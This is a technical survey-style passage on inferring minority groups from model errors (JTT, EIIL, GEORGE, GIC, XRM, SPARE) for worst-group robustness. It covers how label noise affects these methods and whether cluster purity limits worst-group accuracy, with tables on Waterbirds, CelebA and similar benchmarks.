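A classifier that relies on the background makes most of its mistakes where the background is misleading, so its mistakes point to the minority groups. JTT, EIIL and GEORGE use this signal. But a classifier can also be wrong because a bird is half hidden by reeds or mislabeled. Groups based on mistakes may therefore follow difficulty, whatever its cause.

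### Why mistakes point to the minority

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, call the training examples that the first model misclassifies the error set, $E$. JTT then trains a second model to minimise

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x,y)),$$

where $\lambda$ is how many times each misclassified example appears. The first model must stop early, because a network that fits every training example has an empty error set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower outside that range.

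EIIL seems to work differently. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) multiply a trained model's outputs by a number $w$, set to 1, and measure how fast the loss changes with $w$. They look for the division of the data that makes this rate as large as possible. They prove that if the model uses only the spurious feature, this division separates the examples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it doesn't.

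With two classes, this search is closely related to JTT's. The following argument comes from no paper. Let the labels be $y_i=\pm1$ and let $f_i$ be the model's output, whose sign is its prediction. With the logistic loss, example $i$ contributes

$$d_i=\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log\!\big(1+e^{-w y_i f_i}\big)\Big|_{w=1}=\frac{-y_i f_i}{1+e^{y_i f_i}}.$$

This is positive if the model is wrong and negative if it is right. Mistakes and correct predictions in the same group partly cancel, so the total over two groups is largest when one group contains all the mistakes and the other all the correct predictions. In practice, EIIL only approximates this division, because it adjusts the assignments gradually and may stop before reaching it. On CivilComments, where Creager and colleagues used a faster version of the search, the two groups were exactly the model's mistakes and its correct predictions.

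Confident mistakes contribute most. At an output of size 4, a wrong prediction contributes 3.93, compared with 0.07 for a correct one. An ordinary landbird in a forest that is mislabeled "waterbird" is an example of a confident mistake.

GEORGE has the same weakness on Waterbirds and CelebA. On these datasets, it clusters images by their distance from the decision boundary, which Sohoni and colleagues call the loss component of the features. This distance alone does not show why an image is hard for the model to classify.

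### What wrong labels do to an error set

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training images belong to a minority group, and a model misclassifies 40% of them and 2% of the other 950. The error set then contains 20 minority images and 19 majority images, so it identifies the minority group with a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.40.

Now suppose a random 5% of the labels are wrong and the model predicts the true class for all 50 of those images, so each counts as a mistake. The table compares the two cases, counting only correctly labelled images as minority or majority. The last two rows assume that JTT repeats the error set 20 times.

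| | All labels correct | 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minority images in the error set | 20 | 19 |
| Majority images in the error set | 19 | 18 |
| Wrongly labelled images in the error set | 0 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Minority share of the second training set | 25% | 15% |
| Wrongly labelled share of the second training set | 0% | 38% |

The minority still gains weight, but the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 38%. This does more damage than an ordinary loss of precision, because wrongly labelled majority images in the error set train the model to predict the wrong class, whereas correctly labelled ones only dilute the minority.

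About 47 of the 50 wrong labels are on majority images. If JTT repeats the error set more than about 30 times, these mislabelled images outweigh all the correctly labelled majority images. The best prediction for a typical majority image is then the wrong class, assuming the mislabelled images look like the others.

### What JTT's error sets contained

Liu and colleagues measured how well the error set captured the group on which ERM did worst. The next table shows their measurements, the resulting worst-group accuracy, and the gap closed, which is calculated from the accuracies.

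| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Precision | Recall | ERM | JTT | Group DRO, true labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

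The CivilComments result is weak evidence that the error set helps, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well as group DRO there. The error set has its lowest precision and recall on MultiNLI, where JTT also closed the smallest part of the gap.

Precision looks low partly because it counts only one group. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group is, which makes it possible to estimate the composition of the whole set. On Waterbirds it contained roughly 257 images:

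| Group | Images in the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 4 | 0.1% |

Among landbirds, about 95% of the error set belongs to the minority group, but the set omits most of that group. Among waterbirds, the error set contains nearly all of the minority group, but only about 26% of the set belongs to it. The model was trained on far fewer waterbirds than landbirds, and the whole class is probably difficult for it, even on the usual background.

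These extra waterbirds were useful because repeating them helps balance the two classes. When Liu and colleagues removed all waterbirds on water from the error set, precision rose but worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

In another test, they replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, almost unchanged. On Waterbirds, then, accuracy depended on how many images came from each group and very little on whether the first model had misclassified those particular images. The test kept the group proportions fixed, so it doesn't show that difficulty is harmless when it changes them. It also used the original labels, without added errors.

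*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), which also infers groups from mistakes, reached more than twice JTT's precision on Waterbirds, with somewhat lower recall.

On CelebA, JTT's error set matches the true groups about as well as GEORGE's first clusters do. Blond men make up about 11% of the blond people in the error set, compared with 14% of GEORGE's best cluster. Yet JTT's worst-group accuracy was 27 points higher than GEORGE's. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues used validation group labels to choose JTT's hyperparameters, including when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified. When they chose the hyperparameters by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 40.6%.

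### Experiments with added label noise

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that up to 40% of the class labels in human-annotated image datasets can be wrong. In experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, Oh and colleagues found that 10% wrong labels was enough to harm methods that select high-loss examples.

*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) measured how much label noise harms two methods that retrain only the last layer of a network. The other layers had been trained on correct labels. RAD, called RAD-UW in the earlier experiments, gives extra weight to the mistakes of a heavily regularised classifier. SELF retrains on the mistakes alone, keeping those with the highest loss and balancing the classes.

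In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version in which the noise affected the whole training procedure. The table combines worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds from both papers. Its last three methods are designed to withstand wrong labels.

| Method | Labels used to train the network's features | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
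|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by true groups | Correct | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| RAD | Correct | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| SELF | Correct | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Group DRO, true groups | Noisy | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| END | Noisy | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| kNN-RAD | Correct | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| kNN-RAD | Noisy | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
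| POTER | Noisy | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Random guessing between two classes would give about 50%, so SELF's 7.6% means the classifier had learned the wrong answer for at least one group. The worked example suggests why, since its error set contains about 47 majority images with wrong labels and only 18 with correct ones. A classifier trained on that set alone would learn to reverse its predictions for the majority, and keeping only the highest-loss images would make the imbalance worse.

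With 30% noise, RAD lost about 72 points, while weighting by the true groups lost 7. Most of RAD's loss therefore came from inferring the groups rather than from training the last layer on wrong labels. The results were similar on CelebA, where 20% noise reduced RAD from 83.9% to 0% but reduced weighting by the true groups only from 86.7% to 82.7%. On CivilComments, the same amount of noise reduced RAD only from 81.0% to 77.5%.

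Training the first model with a loss designed to resist label noise does not keep wrongly labelled images out of the error set. The model is more likely to predict the true class of such an image, and that prediction counts as a mistake because it differs from the label.

Group DRO's decline shows that wrong labels are harmful even without group inference. A calculation from the Waterbirds counts, which comes from neither paper, suggests one reason. If the noisy class label and the true background define the groups, and 10% of the class labels are wrong, the group "waterbirds on land" contains about 50 real waterbirds and 350 mislabelled landbirds from the majority group. Group DRO gives this group extra weight because its loss is high, but 87% of its labels are wrong.

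### Separating wrong labels from minority examples

END, the method of Oh and colleagues, selects examples by the model's uncertainty instead of its loss. Uncertainty depends only on the model's prediction, so a wrong label does not change it. If a model is confident that an image shows a landbird, mislabeling the image "waterbird" makes the loss large but leaves the uncertainty small. In a simplified linear setting, Oh and colleagues prove that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole, but are more common among those with the highest loss.

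The model must also avoid memorising wrong labels and being overconfident, so END uses a noise-resistant loss and a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its weights. END's worst-group accuracy barely changed with label noise, but it was about 8 points below RAD's when all the labels were correct. Uncertainty cannot separate a landbird on water from one half hidden by reeds, because the model may be unsure about both.

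kNN-RAD corrects the labels before looking for mistakes. It gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the feature space, then runs RAD. This almost eliminated the damage when the features came from correctly labelled data, but Jo and colleagues found a much larger decline when they didn't.

They also tested errors that affect only the minority groups. When the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, kNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. If most of a waterbird's neighbours are wrongly labelled waterbirds on land, a vote among them will keep a wrong label or replace a correct one.

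POTER, the method Jo and colleagues propose, weights training images by their features instead of their loss. It uses a pretrained network to compare each image with minority validation images of the same class label, and gives more weight to images close to them. For example, it compares a landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" with real waterbirds on land. The landbird's features are usually far from theirs, so it gets little weight. With 60% of the minority labels wrong, POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds. Unlike GEORGE, it needs a validation set with correct class and group labels.

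*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a small set with group labels, and reports very little loss of worst-group accuracy when the other training labels are noisy. Its method gave high weight to most correctly labelled minority examples and almost none to wrongly labelled ones. These results suggest that minority examples can be separated from mislabelled ones, but both methods need information from outside the training set.

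A more optimistic view is that the loss contains enough information if the method tracks it over time. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that mislabeled examples have erratic losses, while minority examples have consistently high ones. Its method repeatedly selects the examples with the highest loss during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this did better than random selection with 10% and 20% label noise. But the experiment tested performance on images outside the training distribution, not worst-group accuracy.

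Liu and colleagues found that the losses of minority examples are not always consistently high, which counts against relying on consistency to identify them. They tracked the highest-loss fifth of Waterbirds examples while training a method that keeps updating this selection. The share of waterbirds on land in that fifth varied between 1% and 10%, even without added noise. JTT's worst-group accuracy was also lower when its error set was updated every 10 epochs (77.1%) than when it was updated every 50 (88.6%).

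### When the model already relies on the right feature

Label noise can also determine whether a model's mistakes are related to the spurious attribute. Creager and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST where the model decides whether a digit is below five. Colour agrees with the given label in 85% of training images, and the digit's shape agrees with it except where the researchers flipped the label.

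With 25% of the labels flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape does. The ERM model relies on colour, so it misclassifies the images whose colour doesn't match their label. EIIL used these mistakes to form useful groups and reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 13.8% for ERM and a maximum of 75% for a classifier that uses only shape.

When fewer than 10% of the labels are flipped, shape is more reliable. ERM learns shape and does well, but EIIL fails. The ERM model's mistakes are mostly digits with flipped labels, so shape predicts the given label in one inferred group and the opposite label in the other. The new model is trained to use a feature that works the same way in both groups, so it ignores shape.

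Creager and colleagues confirmed the explanation by replacing the ERM model with a classifier that used only colour. EIIL then did well at every noise level. The inference step depends on a first model whose errors come from relying on the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a partly trained first model, which they suspect relies more on the background.

EIIL can help even when its mistakes don't come only from the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, where ERM also uses features of the birds themselves, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with true labels.

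### Rare groups and hard groups

Sohoni and colleagues give two reasons a model can do badly on a group, even with perfect labels. The group may be rare, so that it contributes little to the average loss and ordinary training neglects it, or it may be inherently hard, because its examples resemble those of another class. They define a task's inherent hardness as the lowest worst-group error any model could achieve. Reweighting can correct for rarity, but it cannot reduce worst-group error below that limit.

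Suppose 100 benign and 100 malignant skin lesions all have the same features. A model that calls a fraction $a$ of them malignant is wrong on a fraction $a$ of the benign lesions and $1-a$ of the malignant ones. The two error rates add up to 100%, so the larger is at least 50%. Giving more weight to the benign lesions moves errors to the malignant ones without reducing the total.

Group DRO cannot detect this situation from the loss. It keeps giving weight to the group with the highest loss, even when that group cannot improve, which leaves less weight for any rare group that would benefit.

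A group may also be hard only for a particular model. Sharper photographs or a better network might reveal a difference that the current features do not capture. Poor results from group DRO therefore suggest that reweighting is the wrong remedy, but they do not prove that the group is inherently hard.

### The biopsy cluster

On ISIC, GEORGE found a cluster of this kind that may be more useful than the groups the researchers were looking for. The main labelled groups were benign lesions with and without a coloured patch. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also split the lesions without a patch into separate clusters. In one of these clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for a diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in each of the others.

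GEORGE received no labels showing which lesions had needed a biopsy. Doctors had found these lesions harder to classify, and ERM also performed worse on them, with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.922 for lesions without a patch and 0.957 overall.

Using the cluster as a training group did not help. AUROC for the biopsy group barely changed with either GEORGE or true group labels, as one would expect from a hard group. Overall AUROC fell to 0.927 with GEORGE and to 0.933 with true labels.

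The cluster was more successful as a warning. ERM's AUROC on the worst cluster was 0.893, which is closer to its true performance on the biopsy group than the 0.922 for lesions without a patch. Sohoni and colleagues point out that a threshold chosen from overall performance would miss more cancers among these difficult lesions than intended. A hospital could respond by choosing a different threshold or sending such cases to a specialist, even if reweighting doesn't improve the model.

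The biopsy cluster doesn't help a researcher who wants the model to ignore coloured patches, because it only divides one of the two groups. A doctor would still find it useful, since it identifies the patients for whom the model is least reliable. For the doctor, the presence of a patch is mostly an accident of how someone took the photograph. Purity and recall measured against the patch labels reflect only the researcher's view, so the biopsy cluster scores no higher than an arbitrary subset of the same group of the same size.

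But difficulty alone doesn't make a cluster important. Sohoni and colleagues could check what the cluster meant because ISIC includes biopsy records. Without those records, its high loss could just as well have suggested blurred photographs or wrong diagnoses. Someone has to look at the examples before deciding whether to correct their labels, collect more of them or give them more weight in training.

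## Whether purity sets a ceiling on worst-group accuracy

Wrong group labels usually lower worst-group accuracy, so it is natural to suppose that a method can do no better than its clusters allow. The argument for such a ceiling has three steps:

1. For a given training method, the true group labels lead to the highest worst-group accuracy.
2. Errors in the labels can only reduce it.
3. Purity measures the errors, so clusters of a given purity have a maximum worst-group accuracy, which only purer clusters can raise.

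The claim that purity sets a ceiling on worst-group accuracy is stronger than the claim that purer clusters tend to help. If impure clusters led to the same worst-group accuracy as the true group labels, that would rule out a low ceiling, and if clusters led to clearly higher accuracy, that would show that the true labels are not the upper limit.

### Better groups or better training

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* blames inaccurate groups for the gap between inferred and true labels. Its method, GIC (2024), trains a small classifier to predict the spurious attribute from an image's features. The predictions should match the class labels in the training data, but the link between prediction and class should change in a second dataset with a different mix of groups, called the comparison data. With $y$ for the class and $\hat a$ for the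 predicted attribute, GIC minimises

$$H(y,\hat a)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y\mid\hat a)\big).$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is low when the predictions match the class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), weighted by $\gamma$, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. With $\gamma=0$, GIC is an ordinary classifier for the class.

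In the main experiments, the comparison data is the validation set. In Waterbirds, an image with a water background shows a waterbird 85% of the time in the training set but only 22% of the time in the validation set (calculated here from the group counts). The KL term is therefore large for a classifier that predicts the background and zero for one that recognises the birds, because the latter's predictions match the class equally well in both sets. CelebA gives a much weaker signal, because blond men make up about 1% of both sets. When the comparison data has no class labels, GIC compares the images' features instead.

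GIC's recall for minority groups was above 60% on all four datasets tested, and above 80% on Colored MNIST, CelebA and CivilComments. On almost every dataset, its precision was higher than that of groups from an ERM model and groups from EIIL's search. The paper gives the individual values only in a chart.

The next table gives the worst-group accuracy of four training methods using each set of groups. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, upsampling repeats the inferred minority, and Mixup combines pairs of images.

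| Training method | Waterbirds: ERM groups | Waterbirds: EIIL groups | Waterbirds: GIC groups | CelebA: ERM groups | CelebA: EIIL groups | CelebA: GIC groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| Subsampling | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Upsampling | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Mixup | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% |

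GIC's groups did best with every training method, which supports the view that better inference helps. With group DRO on CelebA, they raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.1%. Keeping GIC's groups but replacing group DRO with Mixup raised it further, to 89.4%. Even EIIL's less accurate groups did better with Mixup than GIC's did with group DRO.

Purity could still set a different ceiling for each training method. The table is consistent with this, but such a ceiling would be much less useful, because someone who reaches 82.1% with group DRO cannot tell from cluster purity whether to improve the clusters or change the training method.

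How much the errors reduce worst-group accuracy also depends on the training method. In the paper's comparison, group DRO reached 89.9% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA with true labels, and 9.7 and 5.1 points less with GIC's groups. With Mixup, GIC's groups were 2.9 points short of the true labels on Waterbirds and matched them on CelebA.

### Whether some errors help

LISA is the version of Mixup that uses true group labels. It combines two images of the same class with different attributes, such as a blond woman and a blond man, or two images of different classes with the same attribute. On Waterbirds it blends the pixels, and on CelebA it pastes part of one image onto the other. In both cases, the attribute becomes less predictive of the class.

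The GIC paper suggests that inferred groups can be better than true ones for improving worst-group accuracy. Of the CelebA images that GIC put in the wrong gender group, 91.7% were of women, typically with short hair. The rest were mostly of long-haired men. On Waterbirds, 71.3% of the errors were water backgrounds that GIC labelled as land, often because they contained trees or other greenery.

According to the paper, such errors harm methods that rely on sampling, because they add blond women to the group meant for blond men. But they might help Mixup. Mixing an image of a blond woman with one of a long-haired blond man produces another image with long blond hair, so the usual link remains. Mixing it with an image from GIC's group, even one of a short-haired woman, may break the link more effectively.

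If this is right, errors do not always reduce accuracy, but the paper's comparison with LISA gives the idea little support. The last column shows GIC when no group labels are used to choose when training stops.

| Dataset | LISA, true labels | Mixup, GIC groups | Mixup, GIC groups, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.3% | 72.2% | 65.1% |
| Waterbirds | 89.2% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
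| CelebA | 89.3% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| CivilComments | 72.6% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

GIC leads by 0.1 points on CelebA, where LISA's standard deviation is 1.1. On Waterbirds, where GIC makes the same kind of error, it trails by 2.9 points. The results show that the errors hardly reduce worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, but not that they help. A direct test would be to start from the true labels, move only the short-haired women into the men's group, and run LISA again.

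GIC also needed true group labels for the validation set to reach these figures. Without them, its accuracy was 2.5 to 7.1 points lower.

The example of the short-haired women still has some merit, because a classifier may rely on hair length more than on gender. In that case, GIC's label describes the spurious attribute better than the official label does, but purity measured against gender would count GIC's label as an error.

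### When the given labels describe something else

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) compared inferred and human group labels using the same training method for both. XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the training data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other half, XRM is likely to replace the example's label with that prediction. This makes both networks rely more on the spurious attribute. After training, XRM infers that an example belongs to the minority if at least one network misclassifies it, judged by its original label.

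XRM chooses its settings by counting the replaced labels, and it also infers groups for the validation set. The XRM results below therefore use no human group labels in training or tuning. All figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Group DRO: classes only | Group DRO: human labels | Group DRO: XRM | Subsampling: human labels | Subsampling: XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
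| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 77.7% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 52.4% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% | 9.9% | 65.2% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% | 77.0% | 77.6% |

With group DRO, XRM's groups were far better than class labels alone on every dataset where human labels made a large difference. They beat the human labels on Waterbirds and CelebA by only 1.6 and 0.8 points. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, group DRO had a standard deviation of 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA, so these leads could easily be due to chance.

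Colored MNIST is different because XRM won by almost 60 points. Pezeshki and colleagues report that XRM perfectly identified the digits in minority colours. The human labels must have divided the data in some other way, and they were no more useful than the class labels. XRM's groups would have perfect purity measured against colour but poor purity measured against the human labels. The result shows that a dataset's own labels may not be the right standard, but it doesn't show that errors are harmless. With group DRO, human labels were ahead by about half a point on average across the other datasets, including a seventh dataset on which group labels made almost no difference.

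Creager and colleagues found something similar in 2020, when they compared EIIL with invariant risk minimisation, a group invariant learning method, using the hand-made groups supplied with Colored MNIST for the latter. EIIL's inferred groups did as well as the hand-made groups or better when more than 20% of the class labels were flipped. When between 10% and 20% were flipped, they did worse than the hand-made groups but still better than ERM.

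XRM's other large win, 72.0% against 52.4% for subsampling on MultiNLI, is due more to the low baseline than to XRM. Subsampling with the true labels keeps only about 4% of the MultiNLI training set, because the smallest group has 1,521 examples. Yet Idrissi and colleagues reached 68.9% with the same labels and method. XRM's lead shrinks from 19.6 points to 3.1 if that figure is the baseline.

In the Waterbirds row, group DRO and subsampling performed almost equally well with human labels, but group DRO was 10.4 points better with XRM's groups. XRM's groups therefore looked slightly better than the human labels under group DRO and much worse under subsampling.

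### SPARE's lead on Waterbirds

The revised benchmark of Joshi and colleagues seems to contain a clearer counterexample. On Waterbirds, SPARE reached 91.6% with inferred groups, while group balancing and group DRO reached 88.1% and 85.7% with true groups. SPARE also beat progressive data expansion, which uses true group labels to train first on a small balanced subset, then gradually adds the rest of the data.

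The table gives the highest accuracy among the three methods that infer groups, followed by the three that use true labels in training.

| Dataset | Best with inferred groups | Group balancing | Group DRO | Progressive data expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.6% (SPARE) | 88.1% | 85.7% | 90.3% |
| CelebA | 86.5% (SPARE) | 88.6% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| UrbanCars | 80.5% (SPARE) | 82.7% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
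| SpuCoAnimals | 64.9% (EIIL) | 69.9% | 67.1% | 70.1% |
| SpuCoSun, slow | 65.9% (EIIL) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 67.6% |

The order reverses on CelebA, where all three methods with true labels beat SPARE. Waterbirds is the only dataset in the table where a method with inferred groups scored highest.

Even there, the methods differ in sampling as well as labels. SPARE's sampling can give a small cluster more than an equal share, while group balancing always gives equal shares. The benchmark has no run that applies SPARE's sampling to the true groups, so the lead could come from the sampling rule.

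Tuning may differ too. Joshi and colleagues say they tried 16 random combinations of settings for every method, then reran the best three with three random seeds. But their Waterbirds figures for SPARE and EIIL are the same as those Yang and colleagues published in 2023, which suggests that Joshi and colleagues reused them.

The result with true labels is not a fixed target either. These are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for group DRO with true labels:

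| Experiment | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4% |
| *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) | 90.7% |
| *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* | 89.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1% |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | 86.5% |
| Joshi and colleagues | 85.7% |

Every row uses perfect labels, yet the results span 5.7 points. SPARE's 91.6% is 5.9 points above the lowest result and 0.2 points above the highest.

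A method can beat group DRO on Waterbirds without inferring groups. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, retraining only the last layer on class-balanced held-out data reached 92.6% worst-group accuracy, against 90.7% for group DRO with true group labels. This is probably because backgrounds are evenly split in the Waterbirds validation set. On CelebA, where the held-out data has the same imbalance as the training data, the method reached only 73.7%, against 90.6% for group DRO.

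Even after allowing for these differences, SPARE's result shows that inferred groups can lead to accuracy as high as the best results with true labels. But it is not good evidence that true labels would have done worse under the same training.

Other experiments that keep the training method fixed mostly favour true labels. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, true labels were 5 points ahead on Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender found that correction was usually weaker with SpRAy's labels than with true ones. In the worst case, only 20% of the images SpRAy assigned to a minority group belonged there. Stromberg and colleagues found that random label errors steadily lowered accuracy on CelebA. Label errors therefore usually reduce accuracy, but the size of the reduction varies too much for purity alone to determine it.

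### The same clusters with a better choice of model

Choosing the wrong version of the model causes part of the apparent loss in worst-group accuracy from impure clusters, as GEORGE's results on Waterbirds showed. Sohoni and colleagues made the same comparison for ERM, which separates this effect from the effect of training on the clusters. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Training | Chosen without group labels | Chosen by true worst-group accuracy |
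|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 83.8% |

Choosing the ERM model by true worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy added 5.5 points. Training on the clusters helped under both selection methods, adding 12.9 points under one and 15.0 under the other.

These clusters allow a worst-group accuracy at least 7.6 points above 76.2%. On CelebA, by contrast, true validation labels barely helped, and the clusters did limit the method's accuracy.

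Experiments by Idrissi and colleagues in 2021 suggest that group labels often matter more in validation than in training. Averaged over four datasets, their best method with group labels in training reached 80.5% worst-group accuracy, and their best without them reached 76.2%. Both methods used group labels for validation, and removing the labels from validation lowered every method's accuracy by at least 10.4 points.

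### Equal purity, equal training data

The last step of the argument fails even if true labels are always best and errors always do some harm. Clusters can be no purer than a grouping by class label alone and still supply the same training data as the true groups. The following example is not taken from a paper.

Take the Waterbirds training set and divide each class into a large cluster and a small one:

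| Cluster | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds, large | 3,314 | 0 |
| Landbirds, small | 184 | 184 |
| Waterbirds, large | 0 | 1,001 |
| Waterbirds, small | 56 | 56 |

Purity is 95.0%, the same as if each class were a single cluster. Discarding both large clusters and drawing 112 images from each small one gives a sample with, on average, 56 images from each of the four groups. If the majority images in the small clusters are typical of their groups, this is essentially the sample that subsampling with true labels would produce. Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy with that kind of sample.

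A user would have to know which clusters to keep, but could probably infer this from the losses. Half of the images in each small cluster break the usual link, so a biased model would do worse on these clusters, and group DRO would shift weight towards them. Any ceiling that a purity of 95.0% imposed on this dataset would have to be at least as high as the accuracy that true labels give with subsampling. A user could not tell from such a ceiling whether a particular set of clusters needs improving.

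Even with perfect purity, worst-group accuracy depends on the training method. Using true group labels on MultiNLI, Idrissi and colleagues measured 68.9% for subsampling and 78.0% for group DRO.

### The limits that remain

The only strict limit on reweighting whole clusters comes from precision rather than overall purity. This limit applies to the training data and only indirectly to accuracy. JTT reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA even though blond men made up only about 11% of the blond people in its error set. Mixup can go further than reweighting because it changes the images.

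Inherent hardness limits accuracy directly, but it limits models trained with true labels just as much.

Purity is therefore only a loose, practical ceiling on worst-group accuracy. When the training method, model selection and kind of error stay the same, accuracy tends to level off below the result with true labels, and purer clusters tend to raise it. The correlation that Joshi and colleagues found across hyperparameters fits this pattern. How much better groups can raise accuracy depends on the method and the dataset. On CelebA, GEORGE gained more than 33 points from better clusters, while replacing the inferred groups of *Project-Probe-Aggregate* with true ones added only 0.4 points.
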